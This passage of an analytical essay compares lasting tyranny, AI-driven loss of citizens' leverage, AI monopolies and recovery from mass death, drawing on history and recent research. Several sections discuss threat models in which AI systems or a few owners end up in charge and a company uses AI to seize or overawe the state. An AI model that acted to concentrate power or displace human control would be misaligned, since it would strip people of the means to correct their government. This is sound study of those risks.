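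Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised it, and from about 1980 oil-rich dictatorships were less likely than others to become democracies. This timing fits the theory well, because oil can free a ruler from depending on his citizens only if he receives the money. The evidence also supports a narrower claim, since oil seems to have helped existing dictators survive, but there is much less evidence that it turned secure democracies into dictatorships.

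Norway is the best-known case of a country that stayed a democracy after finding oil. When prospectors found its first large oil field in 1969, Norway had had a constitution since 1814, parliamentary government since 1884 and votes for women since 1913. These established institutions decided how to use the oil money. The government taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, puts the money into a fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year. Norwegians also pay some of the highest taxes in the world.

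But oil never replaced Norway's soldiers, nurses or tax officials, so its government still needed almost everyone. Even a dictator with oil needs some people. In the autumn of 1978, about 37,000 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. The Shah fled in January 1979.

Fear of revolt has also made oil monarchs generous. As protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free food for more than a year, officially to mark national anniversaries. A government whose workers and police were machines that could not strike or change sides would have less to fear from its citizens, and so less reason to pay them. But if AI made food and housing very cheap, providing them would cost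 the government almost nothing. Citizens might then live comfortably, as many Kuwaitis do, but have no way to make the government keep providing for them.

### Soldiers and the vote

Rulers have also needed citizens to fight. Before 1918 about two in five British men could not vote, including many of those in the trenches. That year Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or older who had served in the war. It took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years. Swedish reformers demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote" after the country adopted general conscription in 1901, and men won the vote in 1909. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting eighteen-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

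These cases are suggestive, but other causes also contributed. Swedish workers, for example, had gone on strike for the vote. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no parliament until 1906, and women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in any army.

The decline of mass armies is more useful for thinking about AI. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and most of Western Europe followed after the Cold War. None of these countries took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. Losing one kind of leverage was evidently not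 enough to end voting rights, but all these governments still needed their people as workers and taxpayers.

### Nothing to win it back with

AI could remove several kinds of leverage at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that two things keep economies and governments roughly in line with what people want. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also cannot run without people, so those in charge have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

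Citizens could lose their leverage without anyone plotting it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that does so will fall behind its rivals. Many of the changes would also be popular, since automated government might bring less crime, less petty corruption and quicker services. Much of the paper is about AI systems ending up in charge, but the argument about leverage applies equally if a few human owners and officials remain in charge.

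The loss could be permanent because people have usually regained power by using leverage they still had. Under apartheid, Black South Africans had no vote in national elections and owned little land, but the country's mines and factories could not run without them. Their strikes, together with foreign sanctions, helped to bring about the free election of 1994. Strikes have no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work, and people who pay no taxes cannot withhold them. A state run by machines might also survive failing to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues write that even the worst governments of the past depended on human beings and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet those needs.

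Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income is the obvious remedy, but it could make matters worse. Citizens would then live on payments from a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the income would be a promise, and citizens would have lost the means to punish a government that broke it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI will gain nothing from educating people, employing them or supporting the unemployed, and so will stop. They see a second obstacle to recovery. Outsiders have often risen because the powerful needed their talents, but if money can buy all the talent anyone needs in the form of AI, those who start with money will keep their lead, and today's power structures may become "permanent and frozen".

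The two arguments cover two of the four recovery routes. Kulveit and colleagues explain why revolt from within might fail, and Drago and Laine explain why social change might stop producing new rivals to the people at the top. The other two routes, a leader's death and foreign intervention, get less attention. A leader's death would still change who ruled, but it would not make the new ruler need anyone else. A foreign power could still intervene, but if it also ran on AI, it would have little to gain from freeing people it did not need.

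People sometimes grant rights to others who cannot demand them, so "nothing to win it back with" is still too strong. In 1967 more than 90 per cent of Australian voters agreed to remove from the constitution passages that discriminated against Aboriginal people, who made up about 1 per cent of the population and had very little power to insist. But those voters had leverage over their own government. If almost nobody outside a small ruling group had any, regaining rights would depend on that group's conscience.

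### Votes, property, law and AI advisers

Retired people neither work nor fight, but democratic governments pay them pensions and fear their votes. Skeptics can reasonably ask why everyone else couldn't live the same way. Part of the answer is that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

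A vote also matters only if officials count it. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. By 1904, after the state had imposed literacy and property tests, the number had fallen to 1,342, even though the federal constitution still barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Black Southerners did not recover the vote in full until 1965, with help from Congress and the courts. They also had some leverage themselves. In Montgomery, Alabama, where they made up about three-quarters of bus passengers, they refused to ride the segregated buses for more than a year.

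Income from property could replace wages for people who own enough of it. A family that owned shares in AI companies could do well in an economy that did not need its work. But the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, and ownership of AI may be even more concentrated. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even people with savings could suffer if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy.

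People rely on laws to protect their property and votes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the law has stayed tied to human interests partly because human officials and judges apply it and can use their discretion. If AI drafts and interprets laws, they may become too complicated for the people they are supposed to protect.

AI could give anyone an adviser to explain a new law, detect when officials broke it and find others with the same complaint. This would help people understand what is happening to them but would do little for their leverage, because a person can know exactly what the government is doing and still have no means of stopping it. The adviser would also have to serve its user's interests rather than those of the company or state that supplied it.

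Voters could defend the courts, and the courts could defend property. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these protections would work better together than separately, because influence in one area can just as easily weaken another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public opinion, and an AI industry that produced most of a country's wealth would have much more to spend. Still, a government that wanted to ignore its citizens would have to get past all these protections, which could take a long time in a country like Norway.

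### Jobs in 2026

All this assumes that AI will make most human work unnecessary, which has not happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the American economy. But they found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10 per cent. The exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

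It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. When the first version of the study appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology companies. But they report that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. They describe their results as patterns, not proof of what caused them.

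The pattern resembles the beginning of what Drago and Laine predicted, which was that companies would first stop hiring at entry level and then lay off people further up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and that the declines are concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the task instead of helping a person do it. The second stage has not begun, and employment has even grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice. The second stage may never begin, because AI can also create work. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, accepts that AI might raise demand for tasks it cannot do and create new tasks, as computers created jobs in IT support.

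The most important number for citizens' leverage is the share of the economy's income that goes to workers. In the United States it has been around 60 per cent for over a century, so American workers as a group can still do enormous damage by stopping work. But healthy figures may give little warning that this leverage is about to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages then collapse before AI can do everything. If that is right, workers could feel most secure shortly before they lose their leverage.

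### Acting while people are still needed

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios move towards catastrophe without resisting, because Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out conflict and organised opposition. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank.

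Acemoglu and Robinson's theory partly supports him. In their account, people demand lasting rights when they have power they expect to lose. Workers who believe AI will replace them are in this position, and they could use strikes and votes now to win concessions that would be hard to take away later, such as shares in AI companies or a rule that only human police may use force against citizens.

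They would have to do it while most of them still had jobs and many were getting richer. They would also need help from people with more power, and Bales warns that the rich may see little reason to act, because their money shields them from much of the harm AI does. A country that held back alone might fall behind others, so some of the rules would have to be international. Norway faced an easier version of the problem, because it decided how to share its oil money while the state still depended on its citizens for nearly everything else.

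## A permanent AI monopoly: Standard Oil, AT&amp;T and today's AI companies

Monopolies raise prices and slow progress, but they are irreversible only if nothing will ever end them. The two best-known American monopolies, Standard Oil and AT&T, both ended, and each time the government forced the company to break up. Norway can tax its oil companies heavily because its government is stronger than they are. A government might not be stronger than a single AI company on which its economy and army depended.

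### How two monopolies ended

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and ten years later it refined about 90 per cent of American oil. It ran large, efficient refineries, got secret discounts from railways, and bought rivals that could not match its prices. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust that held the group together. Rockefeller's lawyers regrouped the business under a company in New Jersey, where the law was friendlier.

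Competitors did more damage to Standard Oil than Ohio did. Drillers struck a huge oil field at Spindletop in Texas in 1901, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew on oil that Standard did not control. By 1911 Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 65 per cent. That May the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 companies. Rockefeller kept a stake in each of them, and the shares soon rose in value.

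AT&T's monopoly lasted much longer because the government protected it for most of its life. After AT&T's founding patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies started, and by 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913 it agreed to connect the remaining independents, and regulators came to accept one national network as long as they could control its prices. By the early 1980s AT&T had about a million employees, and its revenue equalled about 2 per cent of the American economy.

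Microwave radio then allowed a small company, MCI, to carry calls between cities without laying cable. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the department to drop the case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network. William Baxter, the official in charge, refused, and President Reagan did not overrule him. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent to little more than half by the mid-1990s.

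Some economists think competition would have ended Standard Oil's monopoly even if the courts had not broken it up. That is harder to believe of AT&T, because regulators had kept out most of its competitors. An AI monopoly would therefore be permanent only if new competitors kept failing and every government strong enough to break it up remained unable or unwilling to do so.

### Rising costs and returns to scale

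Training a leading model might become too expensive for most competitors. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. This cost had roughly tripled every year for leading models. At that pace, it would reach about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which hardly any company could pay. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow eventually, since no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

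Running a finished model for one more customer costs little, so large companies have an advantage. Suppose two companies each spend $4 billion on a model. If one has 100 million customers and the other has 10 million, the first must recover $40 from each customer and the second $400. The larger company can charge less, win more customers and lower its cost per customer again. The same model can write code, check contracts and plan holidays, so the advantage carries over across industries.

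Despite this, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition in November 2024. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. A large investment in one model gives a company little protection if the model is out of date within months and every competitor has to pay for the next one. Rising costs limit how many companies can compete, but they don't by themselves leave only one.

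### A lead that compounds and a lead that closes

A company might gain a permanent lead if its own AI did its research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technical progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. They expect the biggest gains in fields that need few slow experiments, such as computer science. The first company to automate its research could build better AI, which would speed up its research further.

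Followers also have ways to catch up. They hire the leader's staff, read its papers, train their models on its models' answers and avoid its mistakes. Let *g* be the leader's initial lead, measured in months of progress at today's pace. Suppose that each year better AI adds a fraction *a* to the lead, while followers make up a fraction *c*. After *t* years the lead is

*g* × (1 + *a* − *c*)ᵗ

The table starts with a lead of four months and uses invented rates.

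| Years from now | Followers close the lead (*a* = 20%, *c* = 50%) | The lead compounds (*a* = 50%, *c* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 2.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 5 | 0.7 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 3 days | 55 months |

Whether the lead grows depends only on whether *a* is larger than *c*, not on the size of the initial lead. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) looks for a similar tipping point in simulations of the "data flywheel", in which a company with more users collects more data, improves its product and attracts more users. In the simulations, a market with several competitors turns into a monopoly when the flywheel is strong enough. A leader can also make *c* smaller, for example by keeping its best models to itself or buying up the chips its followers need.

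But even a lead that compounds need not be permanent. Suppose research speeds up by 30 per cent a year for everyone, and a follower stays four months behind on the calendar. The lead, measured in progress, then grows as in the right-hand column, because every four months contain more progress than the last. The follower still reaches each level four months after the leader. If research became ten times as fast, those four months would contain more than three years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then be able to take the follower's chips, disable its data centres or persuade a government to ban it. Unless the leader did something like this, the follower would continue to reach each level four months later.

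### Who has led since 2023

So far, rivals have mostly kept up with the leader. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 tests into a single capability score for each model. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

These figures make the race look more open than it was, because many of the 17 replaced a model from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the lead passed between companies nine times by June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these changes were smaller than the margin of error. OpenAI held the lead for about 86 per cent of the time between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026. A later, undated count by Globaia, a website that charts the same index, gives 12 changes between companies since March 2023.

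The stronger evidence against a monopoly is that competitors are close behind the leaders. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by four months, up from three in their October 2025 study. They also put the gap at 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year, so by that measure the gap is nearly seven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

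A company therefore can't rely on one achievement for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models that run on a home computer's graphics card lagged the best models by a year or less. The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, concludes that AI models are becoming a commodity if the top model's lead over the rest has really shrunk from 26 per cent to 6. But percentages of the ECI, Epoch's index of model capabilities, mean little because its zero point is arbitrary, so the lag in months is a better guide.

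There is also little public sign that any company's lead is compounding. If AI were greatly speeding up research, the leading score should accelerate, but Epoch AI found that it rose in a roughly straight line from September 2024. Globaia's latest figure for the leading score, 174, would be above that line. However, Epoch revises old scores when it adds tests, so figures from different dates are hard to compare. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently doubled about every month. The researchers evidently find the agents useful, but this figure doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

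### Unreleased models, money and chips

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. For example, Google DeepMind announced a mathematics system in May 2026 that Epoch AI's database lists as unreleased, with no score. A company that kept its best models to itself could be far ahead while appearing to be in a close race. Competitors would also be unable to learn from those models' answers. But the company would lose the income from selling the models, which it might need to pay for the next ones.

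Competitors on the leaderboard may also share owners and suppliers. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion piece, describes how Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, which then spend money on the investors' cloud computing. The stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Sharma argues that such deals tie the most promising challengers to the companies they might otherwise displace. He also thinks the investment is a bubble, and writes that AI-related capital spending accounted for more than 90 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. If it is a bubble, some of today's giants may be fragile.

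In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace such links among about 9,700 organisations. They point out that a company controlling a scarce input, such as computing power, can set the terms on which others get it. Their map cannot include private deals and is most detailed around the large model developers they started with.

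Chips are the most concentrated part of the industry. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, points out that a high share does not prove monopoly power, because customers may simply prefer the best product. Nvidia also depends on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. A company that wanted to control the whole chain would have to overcome the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments.

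Better chips alone will probably not keep one company ahead for good. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports that Nvidia's technology and American export controls give the United States about ten times as much AI computing power as China, but a lead of only about seven months. The gap might be wider if Chinese developers could not learn from American models, so a leader that shared nothing could stay further ahead.

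### Antitrust cases in 2026

American officials are asking more questions about Nvidia than about any model developer. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. Open models are one of the main ways that trailing developers keep up with the leaders, so such control could affect competition among developers as well as chip prices. Nvidia promises that the site will keep working with Nvidia's competitors. A wider investigation of the company began under President Biden and may not lead to any action.

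The department is also examining a deal from December 2025 in which Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a competing chip designer, and hired its chief executive. Officials want to know whether Nvidia arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* reports that the department could fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia is worth $5.4 trillion, so a fine would matter little to it.

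Courts have become cautious about break-ups too. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, but in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

Antitrust law can also hinder companies that want to slow down. A California lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of illegally agreeing to delay AI development, according to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* ("Lawsuit"). The suit relies heavily on an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 12 September and on the public support the essay received from leaders of the other three companies. A ban on all such agreements would keep the companies competing, but it would also stop them from jointly delaying a system that none of them could control.

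These cases are slow. The federal government needed nearly five years to break up Standard Oil and almost ten to break up AT&T. If AI did produce a century of progress in a decade, technology would change radically during another case as long as AT&T's.

### When a company can resist its government

Nobody has an AI monopoly today, and no company is rich enough to ignore a large state. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns 1 per cent of the world's income. AT&T's revenue was about 2 per cent of the American economy, and the government still broke it up. In 2026 the Pentagon could still shut Anthropic out of military work, and the company's only defence was to go to court.

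A government would find it much harder to act against a company it depended on for money, defence and advice. 80,000 Hours imagines an American company called Apex AI in a country where, by 2032, AI companies generate most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its partner 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. A council that runs on Apex's AI forecasts economic collapse and victory for China, and the proposal goes no further. Weinberger defended AT&T on similar grounds in 1981. Baxter could reject his argument because he had other sources of advice, and because the army used AT&T's telephones but did not take orders from the company.

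In the extreme case Korinek and Vipra describe, AI could do all work, so the market for AI would be the whole economy. A company that controlled that market would have power well beyond business. Its leaders could use AI to seize the state, but they might not need to if officials never dared to oppose them.

An AI monopoly is therefore reversible as long as a government can tax it, split it up or take it over, and trailing competitors can keep learning. Under those conditions it is more like Standard Oil than like North Korea. It becomes irreversible when it can block both its competitors and its government, and blocking a government takes political power. A company can reach that point while still formally subject to the law, so waiting for an open seizure of power before acting would mean acting too late.

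The history also suggests that a government that protects a monopoly may be more dangerous than one too weak to break it up. Standard Oil dominated refining for about thirty years, mostly without official protection, while AT&T's protected monopoly lasted seventy. A government that relied on one AI company to stay ahead of a foreign rival would have a strong reason to protect that company. Nationalising it would end the private monopoly but give control of the same AI to people who already command the army.

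People in other countries could be trapped sooner. Like Ohio in 1892, they would face a company based beyond the reach of their courts. They could ban its products, but only by giving up the best AI or building their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. The Dutch and Taiwanese hold on chipmaking already spreads the supply chain a little, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

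## The Black Death and the Second World War: mass death followed by recovery

The Black Death killed about two in five Europeans within five years, and the Second World War killed at least 60 million people in six, whereas dictatorships and monopolies mostly do their damage slowly. Both disasters count as recoverable because population and wealth recovered and the survivors' descendants could still change how they lived. But some of the losses were permanent, and whole regions and peoples did not share in the recovery.

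### Plague, wages and serfdom

The Black Death, an epidemic of bubonic plague, reached Sicily in October 1347. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) says it killed between 30 and 50 per cent of people in Europe and the Middle East, and also cites a higher range of 40 to 60 per cent. The paper's own population-weighted average, for 274 places with usable records, is 40 per cent. The lowest national estimates are 20 to 35 per cent, in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal, and the highest are about 50 per cent in Italy and 55 per cent in England. Nobody has a reliable figure for eastern Europe.

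Plague kept returning, so in many regions the population fell until about 1450. The average city had regained its pre-plague size by 1500, but mainly because people moved in from the countryside. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. England had about 5 million people in 1300 and about 3 million in 1500.

Surviving workers were worse off at first. Crops went unharvested, prices rose sharply, and English labourers' real wages (what their pay could buy) fell by about 20 per cent in two years. But plague kills people without damaging fields or buildings, so each survivor had more land to work, and employers had to compete for labour. English law capped wages from 1349 and held them down for about a decade, after which real wages rose until the middle of the fifteenth century. In the parts of Italy with good records, the richest tenth's share of wealth fell from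 65–70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

These gains were probably smaller than the wage records suggest, because many labourers could not find work all year. English wages also fell again as the population grew. In Egypt the plague seems to have made workers poorer, because farming relied on irrigation that needed constant upkeep and too few people remained to do it.

Serfs, who owed their lord labour and could not legally leave his land, made up about half of the English population in 1300. By 1400 the share was 35 per cent, and by 1500 only a few thousand serfs remained. Most had moved to places that offered better terms. They had leverage because labour was scarce and they could work elsewhere. AI would reduce workers' leverage by making labour plentiful.

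But scarce labour also gives lords more reason to use force. In eastern Europe, lords introduced or tightened serfdom after 1500, and it lasted until the nineteenth century. Jedwab and colleagues discuss two likely reasons: eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns where a runaway could find work, and its rulers depended on nobles for their armies, so they let the nobles impose serfdom. Russian serfs may not have shared in Europe's recovery even by 1800.

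### War, occupation and economic recovery

Estimates of deaths in the Second World War run from about 60 to 85 million, or 2.6 to 3.7 per cent of the 2.3 billion people alive in 1940. The range is wide partly because China's records are poor and historians disagree about which famine deaths to include. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, roughly one in seven. Poland lost nearly 6 million, about one in six, and half of them were Jews.

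Production recovered quickly. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that German output in 1946 was about two-fifths of its 1938 level, but that it had passed that level by 1954. Japanese output halved between 1940 and 1945 and passed its 1940 level in 1953, although output per person took until 1956.

Germany and Japan also changed politically after Allied armies removed both governments and stayed to supervise their replacements. Japanese women voted in a national election for the first time in 1946, and a new constitution, drafted largely by American officials, took effect the next year. West Germany adopted its constitution in 1949. Both countries have remained democracies. This recovery came through outside intervention, in a war that killed tens of millions of people. The intervention did not free East Germans, who lived under another dictatorship for forty years.

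### Recovered for whom?

Historians usually call a society recovered when some total, such as population or output, returns to its old level. How long recovery takes depends on which total they choose.

| What fell | When it regained its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Population of the average European city after the Black Death | By about 1500 |
| Japanese output after the Second World War | 1953 |
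| German output after the Second World War | About 1954 |
| Poland's population after the Second World War | Late 1970s, within smaller borders |
| The world's Jewish population after the Holocaust | Not yet |

There were about 16.6 million Jews in the world in 1939 and fewer than 16 million in 2024. Even if the population passes its 1939 level, the Yiddish-speaking towns of Poland and Lithuania will not return, and later births do not compensate the people who were murdered.

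The plague also destroyed Jewish communities, often by provoking violence against them. At least 363 European cities had a Jewish community when the plague arrived. Christians blamed Jews for spreading the disease, and mobs and town authorities killed or drove out about half of these communities. Jedwab and colleagues report that cities that attacked their Jewish residents then grew about 30 per cent more slowly per century than cities that protected them.

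The same hatred was still detectable in German towns six centuries later. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth compared towns that had attacked Jews during the plague with towns that had not. Towns with plague-era pogroms had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazi Party more votes. After 1933 they deported a larger share of their Jews, and their residents sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The pattern was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

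Voigtländer and Voth use pogroms during the plague as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was, so their study is better evidence that antisemitism can last 600 years than that mass death creates it. The study does suggest that a disaster can turn an existing prejudice into killing. It also gives some reason for hope, since contact with outsiders apparently weakened even a very old hatred.

### What the survivors had to work with

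Both disasters left useful knowledge intact. Enough farmers, masons and priests survived the plague to teach the next generation. Despite the bombing, West German industry had more machinery in 1945 than in 1936, because the Nazis had invested heavily in arms production. Most of the engineers who knew how to run the machinery were still alive.

Survivors could also get help from places that had suffered less. The American mainland was almost untouched by the war, and between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. Economists disagree about how much the aid sped up recovery, but it paid for food, fuel and machines that Europeans could not otherwise have bought.

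The United States was generous in good part because it feared that western Europe would turn communist. Rivalry had also helped survivors of the Black Death. Towns short of workers bid against one another for migrants, and Orvieto in Italy offered newcomers citizenship and ten years without taxes or military service. A single government ruling all of Europe could have enforced wage caps much more easily, because workers would have had nowhere else to go.

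Whether people recover from mass death also depends partly on who else is nearby and what they want. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that European diseases killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. That death rate was far higher than Europe's in the 1340s, and the survivors also faced invaders who took their land and destroyed their states. Millions of their descendants are alive today, but the Aztec and Inca empires never returned.

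### Could people recover from something worse?

A large nuclear war could leave few unharmed regions to send help. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people, mostly because smoke blocks the sun and crops fail. That would be over 60 per cent of humanity, slightly above the highest range of estimates for the Black Death. Other researchers expect much less smoke.

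Luisa Rodriguez examined recovery from disasters this large and larger in two long studies posted on the EA Forum. She drew on the work of Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook for rebuilding civilisation, and Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. Her first study concluded that a disaster would have to kill between 99.999 and 99.9999 per cent of people, leaving 8,000 to 80,000 survivors, before extinction became more likely than not.

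She expects people to survive largely because they would live in scattered groups with different problems. Suppose that 8 million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, each facing the same odds, it rises to 45 per cent, although Rodriguez doubts that so large a group would be so likely to perish. As with the copies of an AI's files, this holds only if the groups fail independently. A cold spell or disease that reached every group would make extinction more likely than the formula suggests.

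Rebuilding would be harder than surviving. In her second study, Rodriguez considered survivors who had lost both industry and farming. She expects they would develop farming again, because it began independently in several parts of the world once the climate became stable. She is less sure about industry, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Historians disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China could have industrialized first, or whether Britain needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention. Some trace the high wages partly to the Black Death. Survivors could learn from books and abandoned engines, but they would have less coal and oil within easy reach.

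Her best guess was that regaining today's technology would take between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000 years. She then calculated humanity's chance of surviving that long, using an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping people out in any year. This gave a chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

Those odds are probably too high. The one in 870,000 figure is based on how long early humans and their relatives survived, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the objection that it ignores how natural dangers might combine with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The method also counts only extinction as failure, though people might survive indefinitely without regaining industry. When Rodriguez posted the draft, more than two years after she had stopped working on it, she warned that parts were probably wrong. She had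 come to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

Preparing could improve the odds of recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, treats the speed of recovery and the share of lost capacity regained as things people can change in advance. The Svalbard seed vault in the Norwegian Arctic, for example, holds more than a million seed samples. Stored knowledge is less dependable, since survivors have to find and understand it.

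Even if Rodriguez's odds are right, recovery could take longer than any regime in history has lasted. Her odds also cover only technological recovery. Survivors could rebuild every factory and power station under a ruler nobody can remove, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a recoverable collapse can coincide with permanent disempowerment.

### Disasters that lead to tyranny, and the reverse

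The Second World War produced one of the longest-lasting tyrannies of modern times, the Kim family's regime in North Korea. Japan had ruled Korea since 1910, and Soviet troops entered in August 1945 because Japan was losing the war. They occupied the northern half and set up the regime there. The First World War had similar effects in Russia, where years of defeat and hunger brought down the tsar in March 1917 and the Bolsheviks seized power that November. Their party ruled until 1991.

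Tyranny can cause mass death in turn. After a fire in the German parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government issued an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The decree stayed in force for the rest of his rule. With no legal opposition left to stop him, he started the war that killed tens of millions of people and removed him from power.

Epidemics also give governments reasons to take new powers. After the Black Death, the French monarchy began regularly collecting the *taille*, a tax that fell mainly on peasants, who were still paying it in 1789. The plague was only part of the reason, because the king also needed money for a war with England.

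The Covid pandemic provides a clearer case. China required people to show a health code on their phones to enter buildings or use public transport, and a red code meant quarantine. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits, many of whom were planning to protest there. The officials had used an infection-control tool for preventive repression, and the police did not have to arrest anyone. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials. Most of China stopped requiring the codes when Covid restrictions ended that December, but the government had shown that it could confine chosen people to their homes by changing their health codes.

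## How to rank lasting tyranny against a recoverable mass-death disaster
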